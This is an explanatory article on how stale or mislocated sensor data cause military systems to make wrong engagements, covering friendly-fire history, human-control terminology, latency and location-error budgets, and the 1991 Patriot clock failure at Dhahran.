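# Automated Action on Late or Misplaced Sensor Data in Military and Security Systems

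## How a late or misplaced reading becomes a wrong action

Armed forces and security services use automated systems to turn sensor readings into actions. For example, a radar detects an aircraft, a computer works out where it is and what it probably is, and a launcher fires a missile, with or without a person's approval. Every such system acts on data that is at least slightly old, and objects can move after the sensor takes its reading. If a radar sweeps the sky every ten seconds and an aircraft flies at 250 metres per second, the aircraft is about 2.5 kilometres from its last recorded position just before the next sweep. A system that fires at the old position will miss the aircraft and may hit something else that has since flown there.

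The victims are often on the side that fired. Mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces, known as friendly fire, are much older than computers. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technology, opens its historical review with a case from 1758. Two detachments of the British Army in Pennsylvania, one of them under George Washington, mistook each other for the French on a foggy evening and killed between 13 and 40 men. Longer weapon ranges have since made the problem harder. An Army officer who worked on the problem told Garamone (1999), in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, that American weapons could kill at a greater range than their crews could tell friend from foe. When a target is too far away for crews to identify themselves, they depend on sensor data.

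### From observation to action

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided the path from sensor reading to action into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Avoiding Fratricide*, the third chapter of a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, divides it into detection, classification, decision and attack. Neither scheme gives position its own step, although much of the trouble starts there. This section therefore uses seven steps: sense, locate, track, identify, decide, act and stop. An air-defence battery might go through them when a fighter from its own side flies home past it.

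The data start to age when the battery's radar senses an echo. Their age is the time between that observation and any action based on it. A computer then locates the echo on a map, which works only if the crew has set the radar's own position, heading and clock correctly. If the heading is wrong, every object on the screen appears rotated around the radar by the same angle. Next the computer joins successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object's position, movement and presumed identity. A track can continue in a straight line after the fighter has turned, or jump to a second aircraft that crosses its path.

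Identification labels the track. The main tool for aircraft is IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly transponders answer. A reliable reply shows that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply shows very little, because neutral aircraft and friendly aircraft with broken transponders do not answer. At the decision stage, the crew or software responds to a missing reply under rules of engagement that determine whether an ambiguous object counts as friendly until proven hostile or hostile until proven friendly.

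The battery then acts on the reading. Modern weapons nearly always go where they are aimed, as *Avoiding Fratricide* points out, and in the overwhelming majority of friendly-fire cases the aim itself was wrong. When the aim is wrong, a more accurate missile is only more likely to hit the wrong target.

The remaining option is to stop the wrong action in time. In the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay, in the Pacific war, the American cruiser *Montpelier* received an order to fire at a set of coordinates in the dark. Her commander had doubts, so he made the first salvo miss on purpose and listened to the ship-to-ship radio for two minutes. Hearing no complaint, he fired to hit. The target was the American destroyer *Spence*. Her crew protested, and the cruiser ceased fire before doing any damage. Few modern weapons allow this, because the first shot is often fatal. A correction has to arrive before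 launch, or at the latest while the missile is in flight and can still be recalled.

Because the stages form a chain, correct information at any one of them can prevent the attack. *Avoiding Fratricide* cites a computer simulation of land combat in which friendly fire disappeared when the forces had either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect identification. Nobody has either in practice, but the result explains why the makers of two rival remedies can each honestly claim to prevent three-quarters of friendly fire.

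### Four faults that look alike

Attacks on the wrong target look much the same from the outside, but at least four different faults in the data can cause them, and these faults need different fixes.

Old data were correct when the sensor recorded them, but the situation has since changed. On 25 July 1944, near Saint-Lô in Normandy, American heavy bombers could not see their targets and aimed at the dust that earlier waves had raised over the German positions. Wind carried the dust towards the American lines, and the later waves followed it. By the official count, bombs that fell short that day killed 111 Americans and wounded 490, although the Office of Technology Assessment attributes most of the short bombing to human error, such as a bombardier steering by the wrong landmark. The remedy for old data is to take a new reading, or not to act without one.

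Imprecise data are up to date but only roughly accurate. A British investigation early in the Second World War found that, of the bomber crews who reported attacking their assigned targets, only a fifth had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. A position accurate to within five miles may be enough to find a city, but it is useless for choosing a building. Better instruments and averaging many readings both help.

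Misplaced data are a worse problem than late data, because they can be fresh and precise. In the Pacific and in Vietnam, artillery observers on the ground often described a target's position correctly relative to themselves but were wrong about where they were, so the shells missed by the same amount. Averaging does not remove this error, because every reading contains it and the readings all agree. Finding it requires comparing the sensor with a reference that does not share the error. Investigators of Flight PS752, the airliner that Iranian air defences shot down near Tehran in 2020, had to deal with this kind of error.

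Data attached to the wrong object may be correct in every other way. Navy dive-bombers ordered to hit Japanese defenders on the small island of Tanambogo instead bombed Gavutu, the island next to it, and killed three US Marines. The order was sound, but the pilots matched it to the wrong island. The Office of Technology Assessment reasonably classifies the case as a navigation error, which shows how easily navigation errors and misattached data overlap.

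Late and misplaced readings need different repairs. Ships, aircraft and ground units share tracks over a radio network called a data link. A faster link reduces latency (the delay that one stage adds), but if the radar's heading is wrong, it only spreads the wrong position sooner. One fault can also cause the other. When a track is a few seconds behind the aircraft, a valid IFF reply may appear to come from somewhere off the track, and the software may assign it to a neighbouring track or to none.

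### How much the machine does

"Automated" covers a wide range of equipment. The least automated is a radar display that only labels tracks. Decision-support systems, which militaries have used since the 1970s, sort intelligence or rank possible targets for a person. MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir, merges feeds from satellites, radars and social media, and the company says it alerts operators when conditions they have set are met. Some weapons steer themselves over the last stretch towards a target that a person chose, sometimes after the radio link has failed. The most automated weapons pick their own targets and fire.

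Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that an objection to one of these systems often does not apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. This is partly right for late and misplaced data. A ten-second-old position is equally old on a display and in a missile's memory, but the systems differ in who has a chance to notice the problem and how long that person has.

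The usual terms for a person's chance to intervene refer to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets once someone has switched it on, and nobody supervises the individual attacks.

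The boundary between having a human on the loop and out of the loop is blurred. *Warfare* (2026), a short handbook entry on autonomous weapons, classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area as out of the loop, even though a commander can switch it off. It puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome in the same category, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than these machines do. Whether a person can react in time seems the right test, since an operator with only three seconds to use a stop button is only nominally on the loop.

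States have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and the American categories are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The governing American text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this phrase does not specify which levels are appropriate. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

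Some American defence writers would drop the word "loop". A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, objects that it suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and argues for stressing the judgment a person makes before the weapon is launched. The objection has force, since nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. But that judgment rests on the data available when it is made, and those data get older the longer the weapon operates alone.

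Requiring human approval does not correct bad data either. If the screen shows the fighter where it was ten seconds ago, the operator's approval is based on that old position. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. People can also act automatically. On 24 July 1944, the day before the main bombing at Saint-Lô, a faulty bomb rack released the lead aircraft's load too early. The other fifteen bombers in the group dropped theirs at once, as the procedure required, and the bombs killed 25 men of an American division and wounded 131.

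### Harm to one's own side

Self-inflicted harm here means harm that a system does to the forces, allies, civilians or equipment of the side that operates it. This is broader than friendly fire, which has no standard definition. The broadest usage of "friendly fire" covers anyone hurt by a weapon from their own side, other than their own weapon. The US Army's training command counts only cases where the shooter believed he was engaging the enemy.

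Two recent cases show why equipment and allies belong in the definition. In December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter returning to its carrier. On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived, so a count of deaths would miss the incident. Its cause is unsettled. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges*, a post on a Norwegian air-defence blog, considers two possible causes, Iranian jamming and poor integration between separately bought systems, and leans towards poor integration.

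Flight PS752 also counts as self-inflicted, since Iranian missiles brought down an airliner leaving Iran's own capital with many Iranians on board. The Minab strike in Iran does not, because it killed civilians on the other side of the war. It counts only as evidence of a fault that could as easily have hit the attacker's own people. The American policy term "unintended engagement" covers both groups. The directive, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, defines it as a use of force that damages people or objects its operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Purely mechanical failures fall outside the subject because they involve no late or misplaced reading. One example is the faulty bomb rack that dropped napalm on a church in Vietnam in 1968, killing 13 civilians.

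A system can also do harm by not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. According to Norsk Luftvern, an American radar aircraft nearby had labelled the jet as friendly. In other cases the same fault, a wrong identity on a track, gets friendly aircraft shot down.

So a designer cannot simply make a system more reluctant to act. *Avoiding Fratricide* sketches the trade-off as a curve, without data. As precautions tighten, total losses fall, then rise again once enemy fire kills more people than the precautions save. The level of precaution that minimises losses depends on what is at stake. During hostilities a US Navy carrier group treats an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise, since one attacker that gets through can disable the ship. Fighters defending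 a wide area with several layers of defence can assume the opposite, because the next layer will get another chance at an intruder. Even in hindsight it can be hard to tell which error occurred. Critics alleged that over-strict identification rules in the 1991 Gulf War let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet. The Defense Department thought, but was not certain, that a surface-to-air missile had shot down the jet.

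### How often it happens

The best-known figure for friendly fire comes from the 1991 Gulf War. *Combat Identification Systems*, a 2001 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, attributes about 24 percent of American fatalities in that war to friendly fire. The Pentagon's original count, which Deseret News reported in August 1991 in *Friendly fire killed 35 of 148 Americans in Gulf*, was 35 of the 148 killed in action, so the percentage excludes deaths from accidents and illness. The 35 died in 28 incidents in which American forces attacked other Americans. Ground units firing on ground units killed 24 of them, and aircraft attacking ground forces killed 11. The count also excludes nine British soldiers who died when American aircraft hit their vehicles.

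Before 1991 the accepted share of casualties caused by friendly fire was about two percent. In *Friendly Fire*, Sa'adah (1992), an Army doctor, traced that number to a French general, Alexander Percin, who took it from a 1915 survey of hospital patients with artillery wounds and called it "certainly far below reality". American manuals repeated his estimate without that warning. A 1982 Army study concluded that the share was under two percent, but its author later conceded that his method was not very sound. Sa'adah went back to the few cases in which medical teams had examined casualties individually to determine whose weapon had caused each wound.

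| Casualties examined | Cases | Friendly-fire share of the dead | Share of dead and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,788 | 16% | 12% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | almost 100 | 24% | – |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 10% (500 autopsies) | 11% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% |

The Vietnam figures are low estimates, since they include only four types of weapon that the enemy was very unlikely to have. Sa'adah regards the Gulf figures as minimums too, because investigators there did not trace the source of every wound. On this evidence the Gulf War was less exceptional than it looked. American losses to the enemy were small, which pushed the percentage up, and American tank shells left traces of depleted uranium that made mistakes hard to deny. Such traces were rare in earlier wars, though after a night battle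 off Guadalcanal the crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* found nineteen hits marked with green dye, the colour used in another American cruiser's shells.

The rate depends on the denominator as much as on the count. Some Army writers preferred to compare the 35 dead with the 20,000 or more enemy killed, which gives a rate well under one percent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that comparison suited a war for survival, in which relative losses help decide who wins. For a limited war, where the question is how many lives will be lost to win, it considered the share of one's own casualties a better measure.

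None of these figures isolates late or misplaced data, and nearly all of them describe people firing weapons by hand and eye. The closest to a breakdown by cause is an Army tally of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam in which the shooter fired directly at the target. It attributes 45 percent to poor coordination between units, 26 percent to misidentification and 19 percent to inexperience, with the rest unknown. The sample is small and was not random, but in the largest group, units did not know where their neighbours were or what they were doing. A shared electronic picture of the battlefield is meant to give them that information, provided that the positions in it are current and correct.

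## Working out how old the data are

A shared picture is current only if each reading reaches its user before the object has moved too far. Engineers check this with a latency budget, which allots a time to every delay between the sensor's observation and the system's action. The total is the greatest age the data should have when the system acts. Multiplying that age by the object's speed gives the distance the object could have moved since the sensor observed it.

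### Adding up the delays

The budget starts with the revisit time, the interval between two looks at the same object. The latest reading can be one full interval old, or two if the radar misses the object once. In civil aviation, EUROCONTROL, the European air-traffic organisation, allows an interval of at most 8 seconds where controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles apart, and recommends 6. These figures come from Alford's *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, a set of slides from New Zealand's air-traffic service. *Don't just comply*, a web page by the manufacturer RTX, gives 5 to 12 seconds for conventional radar.

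The computer then needs time to turn echoes into a position and a track. The nearest public figure for this delay is for ADS-B, a system in which aircraft measure and broadcast their own position. The US regulation *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* (eCFR) allows at most 2.0 seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it, so most aircraft should take less.

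A data link adds delay because each unit must wait its turn to transmit. Link 16, which NATO and Australian forces use, divides each 12-second frame into 1,536 time slots that its users share, according to ADBR's *Tactical Data Link 16*. A unit with one slot per frame may hold a track for up to 12 seconds before sending it. A unit with 24 evenly spaced slots waits half a second at most.

The display takes time to draw the track, a delay that is easy to overlook. EUROCONTROL's specification includes it by assessing performance at the controller's screen instead of at the radar. The last two entries are the time the person takes to decide and the time to effect, which runs from the decision until the weapon arrives. Both depend on the crew, the range and the weapon, so a designer has to measure them for the particular system.

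The table gives two delay budgets for a battery that receives the track of a friendly fighter from another unit's radar. Every value in the quick case is an assumption. The slow case uses public figures where they exist.

| Stage | Quick case | Slow case | Basis of the slow value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor revisit | 1.0 s | 8 s | EUROCONTROL limit (Alford) |
| Processing | 0.3 s | 2 s | ADS-B limit (eCFR) |
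| Data link | 0.5 s | 12 s | One Link 16 slot per frame (ADBR) |
| Display | 0.2 s | 1 s | Assumption |
| Human decision | 2.0 s | 10 s | Assumption |
| **Data age at the decision** | **4.0 s** | **33 s** | |

A fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 1,000 metres in the quick case and 8,250 metres in the slow one. The worst delays rarely coincide. At a random moment, the newest reading is on average half a revisit interval old, and the average wait for a time slot is half the maximum, which cuts the slow case from 33 seconds to 23. The average is useful for predicting typical errors, but a rule about when to fire has to allow for the worst case.

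If the system re-reads the track when the operator presses the button, the time in the decision entry does not add to the age of the position, which depends only on the earlier stages, although the operator's judgment is still based on older data.

Position and identification can also age differently during the time to effect. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second needs 30 seconds to reach an aircraft 30 kilometres away. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper on the American Patriot system (Saǧlam, 2016), the missile receives steering commands in flight and then homes on radar waves that reflect off the target. The position it flies towards therefore stays fresh, but the identification gets 30 seconds older unless somebody checks it again. For a shell aimed at fixed coordinates, the position also ages for the whole flight.

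A budget also fails if the computer cannot keep up. Lin (2026), in *From Radio Measurements to Sensing Services*, a study of tracking drones with mobile-phone base stations, notes that a queue builds when processing a scan takes longer than the interval between scans. If scans arrive every 0.5 seconds and each needs 0.6 seconds of work, results are about 12 seconds late after one minute, and the delay keeps growing. Processing several scans in parallel clears the queue, but each result still takes 0.6 seconds, so a designer has to check throughput and data age separately.

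New objects add a further delay because trackers wait for several detections before confirming a track. Lin's simulated tracker needed three detections in four scans half a second apart, so confirming a track took at least one second. The same rule on a radar with an 8-second sweep would take at least 16 seconds. This wait leaves the crew less time to decide, though it does not make the data older.

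### From age to distance

If a system makes no correction for the delay, its error is

error = speed × age

At 250 metres per second and 4 seconds, the error is 1,000 metres. Most trackers reduce it by extrapolating, which means moving the symbol from its last position in a straight line at its last speed. For an aircraft that really flies straight at constant speed, this removes the whole error. For one that turns or changes speed, the remaining error is at most

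error = ½ × acceleration × age²

A turn at 3 g (three times the acceleration of gravity) is an acceleration of about 29.4 metres per second squared. After 4 seconds the error is up to ½ × 29.4 × 4², or about 235 metres. An exact calculation along the curved path gives 234 metres.

Age matters more once a system extrapolates, because the error then grows with the square of the age. Doubling the age to 8 seconds doubles the uncorrected error to 2,000 metres, but it quadruples the error after extrapolation, to about 940 metres. If the aircraft keeps turning at 3 g for more than about 16 seconds, the extrapolated symbol is further from the aircraft than a symbol left at the last recorded position would be.

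Extrapolation also depends on an estimate of the aircraft's velocity, which is never exact. After a straight-line prediction, the drift depends on the error in that estimate and not on how fast the target flies, according to *Twin-in-the-Loop Optimization and Fundamental Limits of Position--Velocity Estimation in Cell-Free ISAC Systems* (2026). In that study, sensors that measured velocity directly, from the change in an echo's frequency, had roughly a tenth of the velocity error of sensors that inferred it from successive angles. A fuller formula is therefore

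error = position error at observation + velocity error × age + ½ × acceleration × age²

The ADS-B rule requires aircraft to report position to within 0.05 nautical miles, about 93 metres, and velocity to within 10 metres per second. For a 4-second-old reading of an aircraft in a 3 g turn, the position error contributes 93 metres, the velocity error 40 and the turn 235, about 370 in all. Of the 2.0 seconds of delay the rule allows, at most 0.6 may go uncompensated, which is 150 metres at 250 metres per second, and the aircraft must extrapolate its position over the rest.

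A tracker that combines several radars can weigh their readings partly by age. In *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion for Resilient Distributed Radar Sensing* (2026), the uncertainty of each delayed measurement grows over the update period, so an older reading gets less weight than a fresh one of the same quality.

The error eventually stops growing if the object is confined to an area, but an aircraft in open sky has no such limit. *A Kinetic Theory of Encounter-Based Information Propagation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), which is about robots that swap information when they meet, predicts that the error first rises in proportion to the target's movement and then levels off, partly because the target cannot leave the area.

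Researchers who study remote monitoring use the term "age of information" for the time since the newest update they hold was generated. The recorded position of a parked lorry may still be correct an hour later, so theorists have also proposed measures that compare the estimate with the truth. The "age of incorrect information" is how long an estimate has been wrong. The "age of staleness", which *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State* (2026) introduces, is the time since the present estimate was last correct. By the second measure, a wrong position that was right two seconds ago is better than one that was right twenty seconds ago. Both measures require the true position, so they suit tests in which it is known. A battery in action can only use the age of its data and an assumption about how fast the object could have moved.

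### Recording the time of observation

Calculating a reading's age requires the time of observation to be sent with it. This requirement is harder to notice with an extrapolated track, which has two times, the time its position describes and the time of the latest observation behind it. Extrapolation brings the first time up to the present, but the observation is still as old as it was.

Lin gives an example in which a warning system must not use an observation more than 0.5 seconds old. A sensor observes a drone at 1.0 seconds, and the report arrives at 1.4. At 1.6 seconds the warning system requests the drone's position, and the tracker extrapolates the position to that moment. The position looks current, but it is based on an observation 0.6 seconds old, so the system should reject it. If the software had timestamped the report on arrival, it would have calculated an age of 0.2 seconds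 and used it. At 50 metres per second, the top speed in the study, the drone could have moved 30 metres since the observation.

A system that timestamps data on arrival leaves out any earlier delay when it calculates their age. If a congested link delays the data, the calculated age stays the same, so a check for old data fails when it is most needed.

Civil pilots have had the same problem with their weather displays. Many cockpits show a mosaic image that a service provider assembles from ground radars, along with the image's age. That age counts from when the provider created the image, not from when the radars observed the weather, according to a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) safety alert quoted in AIN's *NTSB Issues Safety Alert for Nexrad Users* (2012). NTSB (2012) warned that the weather could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicated, and cited two fatal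 accidents in which pilots had such images available.

AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* reports that a light aircraft broke up in a developing rain shower near Bryan, Texas, on 19 December 2011, although the images available to its pilot should have shown him staying clear of rain. Warnings about the delay in such images have not ended the problem. A writer for Aviation Week thought that hardly any pilot could still be unaware of the delay, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentions this radar imagery, including several in which the pilot misinterpreted it.

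Lin proposes that each track carry the time its position describes, its uncertainty, the time of the last accepted observation, a label showing whether the position is measured or only predicted, and an expiry time. Much of this is already standard in civil systems. The June 2025 edition of EUROCONTROL's message format for tracks (EUROCONTROL, 2025) has a flag for any track whose last update is older than a set threshold, and a field for the ages of the updates from different kinds of sensor.

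Time stamps help only if the clocks agree. If one radar's clock is a second slow, a fighter at 250 metres per second appears 250 metres out of place, even when the reading is fresh.

### Readings that arrive out of order

Readings reach a tracker by different routes, with different delays. A reading taken at 10.0 seconds may therefore arrive after the tracker has used one taken at 11.0 seconds. If the software treats the late reading as current, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second seems to jump 250 metres backwards. The tracker also misjudges the fighter's speed and heading, so its next extrapolation starts from bad values.

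Once the software knows when a reading was taken, it can place the reading at the right point in time. One way is to keep a short history. The tracker for driverless racing cars in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) saves its estimates and the readings behind them. When a late reading arrives, the tracker returns to its last estimate from before the reading was taken, inserts the reading and replays everything since in the right order. The later the reading, the longer the replay takes. *Continuous-discrete multiple target tracking with out-of-sequence measurements* (2021) describes a tracker that avoids the replay by calculating backwards from its present estimate to the late reading's time stamp and making the correction from there.

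An ideal tracker would reach the same answer whatever order its readings arrived in, as *Weighted Information Filtering, Smoothing, and Out-of-Sequence Measurement Processing* (2020) points out, but the ideal calculation is not always feasible. In practice, systems limit storage by processing late readings only up to a maximum delay, according to *On the Forgetting of Particle Filters* (2023). Ignoring older readings seems reasonable for positions, since a very old one adds little. It is riskier for identification, because an aircraft does not change sides in flight and a late IFF reply may be the only one. To use a late reply, the software has to match it to where the aircraft was when it answered.

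A late reading must not make the track look newer than it is. Suppose the latest observation was taken at 11.0 seconds, and a reading taken at 10.0 seconds arrives at 13.0 seconds. The late reading may improve the track, but the newest evidence is still two seconds old. In Lin's scheme, the recorded observation time moves forward only when the tracker accepts a more recent observation.

### Clock drift and the Patriot at Dhahran

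A computer can also get the time wrong when its data arrive without delay. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. Saǧlam adds that it injured 98. Alpha Battery, a Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never fired at the missile, so the deaths resulted from a failure to act rather than a strike on the wrong target.

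The Army had built the Patriot for use in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours at each site. At Dhahran it stood in a fixed position against missiles flying at about Mach 5, and Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), when the radar detected a likely Scud, the computer used its velocity and the time since the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only echoes from a limited area around that point, known as the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirmed the Scud, and if there was none, the system treated the detection as false.

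The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, starting from zero when the crew switched it on. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. Binary notation cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. The stored value was too small by a factor of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The time it calculated therefore fell behind in proportion to how long the system had been on:

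time error = running time × 2⁻²⁰

| Hours running | Time error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. After 100 hours the shift was five times as large. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still four times the limit.

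The rounding error alone does not explain the failure. Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992) that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the system started. If the computer had converted both times in the same way, both would have been about a third of a second slow, and subtracting one from the other would have removed the error.

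Skeel's inquiries showed why the timing error did not cancel. When programmers adapted the old software to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. As a result, the computer was subtracting a slow time from an accurate one.

For two pulses exactly one second apart after 100 hours of operation, the computer calculates an interval of 0.999999 seconds if it uses the old conversion for both. If it uses the old conversion for the earlier pulse and the new one for the later, it calculates 1.3433 seconds and looks for the Scud where it would be a third of a second later. On this account, the error in the old conversion was harmless and became serious only when the new conversion replaced the old one in part of the calculation.

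The Army had two weeks' warning, because on 11 February the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after 8 hours. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders, which American commanders had decided not to use for fear that they might shut the system down. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation, because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

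They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later the Project Office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. According to Saǧlam, the cassettes with the new software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, without the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

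Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds, but the crew had not been told how many hours to wait before restarting. Saǧlam suggests that the software could force a restart after roughly 15 hours and warn the operators two hours ahead. A battery cannot defend anything while it restarts, though, so crews would have to choose when to do it. The six batteries protecting Dhahran's airfields and ports might have been able to take turns.

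Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might still not have saved the barracks. But the shift was easy to calculate in advance. It is the target's speed multiplied by the clock error, just as the first formula multiplies speed by the age of the data. The same 0.3433-second error would produce a shift of only 86 metres for an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second, so a fault that was tolerable against the targets the designers had in mind became disabling against a faster one.

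### What stale data look like on a screen

The Dhahran crew could not have seen the fault on their displays. Saǧlam reports that they were expecting the Scud because a unit further forward had tracked it, but it never appeared on their own screens. In other cases, old data leave visible signs.

If a system only plots the last reported position, the symbol for an aircraft that the sensor has lost stays where it was and can be mistaken for a hovering helicopter. Many trackers avoid this by extrapolating the aircraft's position through the gap, which engineers call coasting. The symbol then keeps moving at its last speed and looks normal, although no new reading supports it. According to Alford, EUROCONTROL's specification requires the surveillance system to indicate when a position is coasted, but showing this to the controller is optional. If it isn't shown, the controller cannot tell a predicted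 position from a measured one.

When a new reading arrives, the symbol jumps by the error that has built up, which is up to 235 metres for a fighter that turned at 3 g during a 4-second gap. A jump backwards along the aircraft's path suggests that the software has used a late reading as if it were new. Air-traffic services look for these faults with statistics as well as by eye. The EUROCONTROL specification covers missed reports that fall in long gaps, uneven intervals between position updates, and errors that repeat in one direction. Such repeated errors can spoil a controller's prediction of where an aircraft is going. Alford's service in New Zealand produces a daily report on its system's performance.

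If a new reading is too far from the predicted position, the tracker may start a second track there while the old one coasts on in a straight line, so one aircraft appears as two. Two sensors with different delays can produce the same result. If the battery's own radar delivers readings one second old and the data link delivers them five seconds old, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second appears in two places 1,000 metres apart unless the system corrects for the delays. The system may then use an IFF reply to label one symbol as friendly and leave the other as an unknown aircraft close behind it.

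Even good tracking produces extra symbols on the screen. Lin simulated five drones on short, straight flights, with perfect clocks and exactly known sensor positions. Under the better of two search methods, about one scan in five showed all five drones within a metre of their true positions and no extra symbols. With a tolerance of five metres, the share rose to about a third in one setting and half in the other. Some of the extra symbols were false and others were real drones in the wrong place, and an operator would be unable to tell them apart on the screen.

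A blank area of the screen is also ambiguous, because a sensor may have searched it and found nothing, or no sensor may be covering it. Lin proposes that the network report these cases separately, so that an operator can keep watching an empty area but look for another sensor when coverage has failed. If the evidence for a track is too old, the object needs to be found again or checked with a different sensor before anyone acts on the track.

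## Checking where the sensor places an object

A recent track can still be in the wrong place, because a radar with a wrongly set heading displaces new readings as much as old ones. Location error, the distance between an object's reported and actual positions, therefore needs its own budget, separate from the one for data age.

### Where location errors come from

An object's place on the map depends on four values, each of which can be wrong: the distance and direction the radar measures, and the radar's own position and heading.

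An error in the radar's own position shifts every aircraft's reported position by the same amount. If the crew enters a position 30 metres too far north, every aircraft appears 30 metres too far north, whether it is 2 kilometres away or 40.

A heading error rotates the picture, so the displacement grows with distance:

displacement = 2 × range × sin(heading error ÷ 2)

A small angular error displaces an object by approximately its range multiplied by the error in radians. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so a 1-degree error displaces an object 20 kilometres away by about 350 metres. At 5 kilometres the displacement is only 87 metres, so a crew that tests its alignment on nearby objects may miss the error.

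Even a perfectly placed radar measures imprecisely. Range errors shift an object's reported position towards or away from the radar and are often similar at all distances. Angle errors shift it sideways, by an amount that grows with distance. An angle error of 0.29 degrees shifts the position by about 100 metres at 20 kilometres and 200 metres at 40.

Errors can also enter coordinates after an accurate measurement. If two maps use different datums, the reference models of the Earth on which coordinates are based, the same coordinates can refer to points several hundred metres apart. Confusing two coordinate formats can cause a larger error. A latitude of 34 degrees and 30 minutes equals 34.5 degrees, because a degree has 60 minutes. Typing it as 34.30 degrees moves the point by 0.2 degrees, or about 22 kilometres.

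Finally, people mishear and mistype coordinates. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, one minute about 1,850 metres and one degree about 111 kilometres, so the effect of a wrong digit depends on which digit it is. An error estimate therefore can't usefully include a "typical" typing error, and manual entry needs checks that catch individual mistakes.

### What averaging removes

Random errors change from one reading to the next, so they partly cancel in an average. If a radar takes N independent readings of a stationary object, averaging them divides the random error by √N but does not reduce a constant offset.

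The table gives a budget for an object 20 kilometres away. The sizes are assumptions.

| Source of error | One reading | Average of 25 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Radar's own position | 30 m | 30 m |
| Range measurement | 50 m | 10 m |
| Angle measurement (0.29°) | 100 m | 20 m |
| **Combined** | **116 m** | **37 m** |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

total = √(30² + 50² + 100²) ≈ 116 m

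Adding the errors together would give 180 metres, which assumes they always act in the same direction. The largest error has the most effect on the total. Removing the 30-metre position error would only reduce the total from 116 metres to 112, while halving the angle error would reduce it to 77.

Suppose the radar also has a 1-degree heading error. The 25 readings still scatter by about 112 metres around their average, but that average is about 350 metres from the object. Software that evaluates a track by how well its readings agree will therefore not detect the error.

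An engineer comparing radar designs over hundreds of deployments can treat heading error as one more random error and include it under the square root when combining errors, because it differs from one deployment to the next. A crew deciding whether to fire should add the heading error in full, because it is constant within their deployment.

### Comparing the error with the distance to friendly forces

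A total of 116 metres means little until somebody compares it with the distance to the nearest friendly unit. If each error in the table follows the usual bell curve, about a third of single readings are off by more than 116 metres, and about 3 percent by more than twice that. A cautious rule adds the other things that can bring harm closer:

minimum distance = possible offset + 2 × random error + reach of the weapon + movement since the observation

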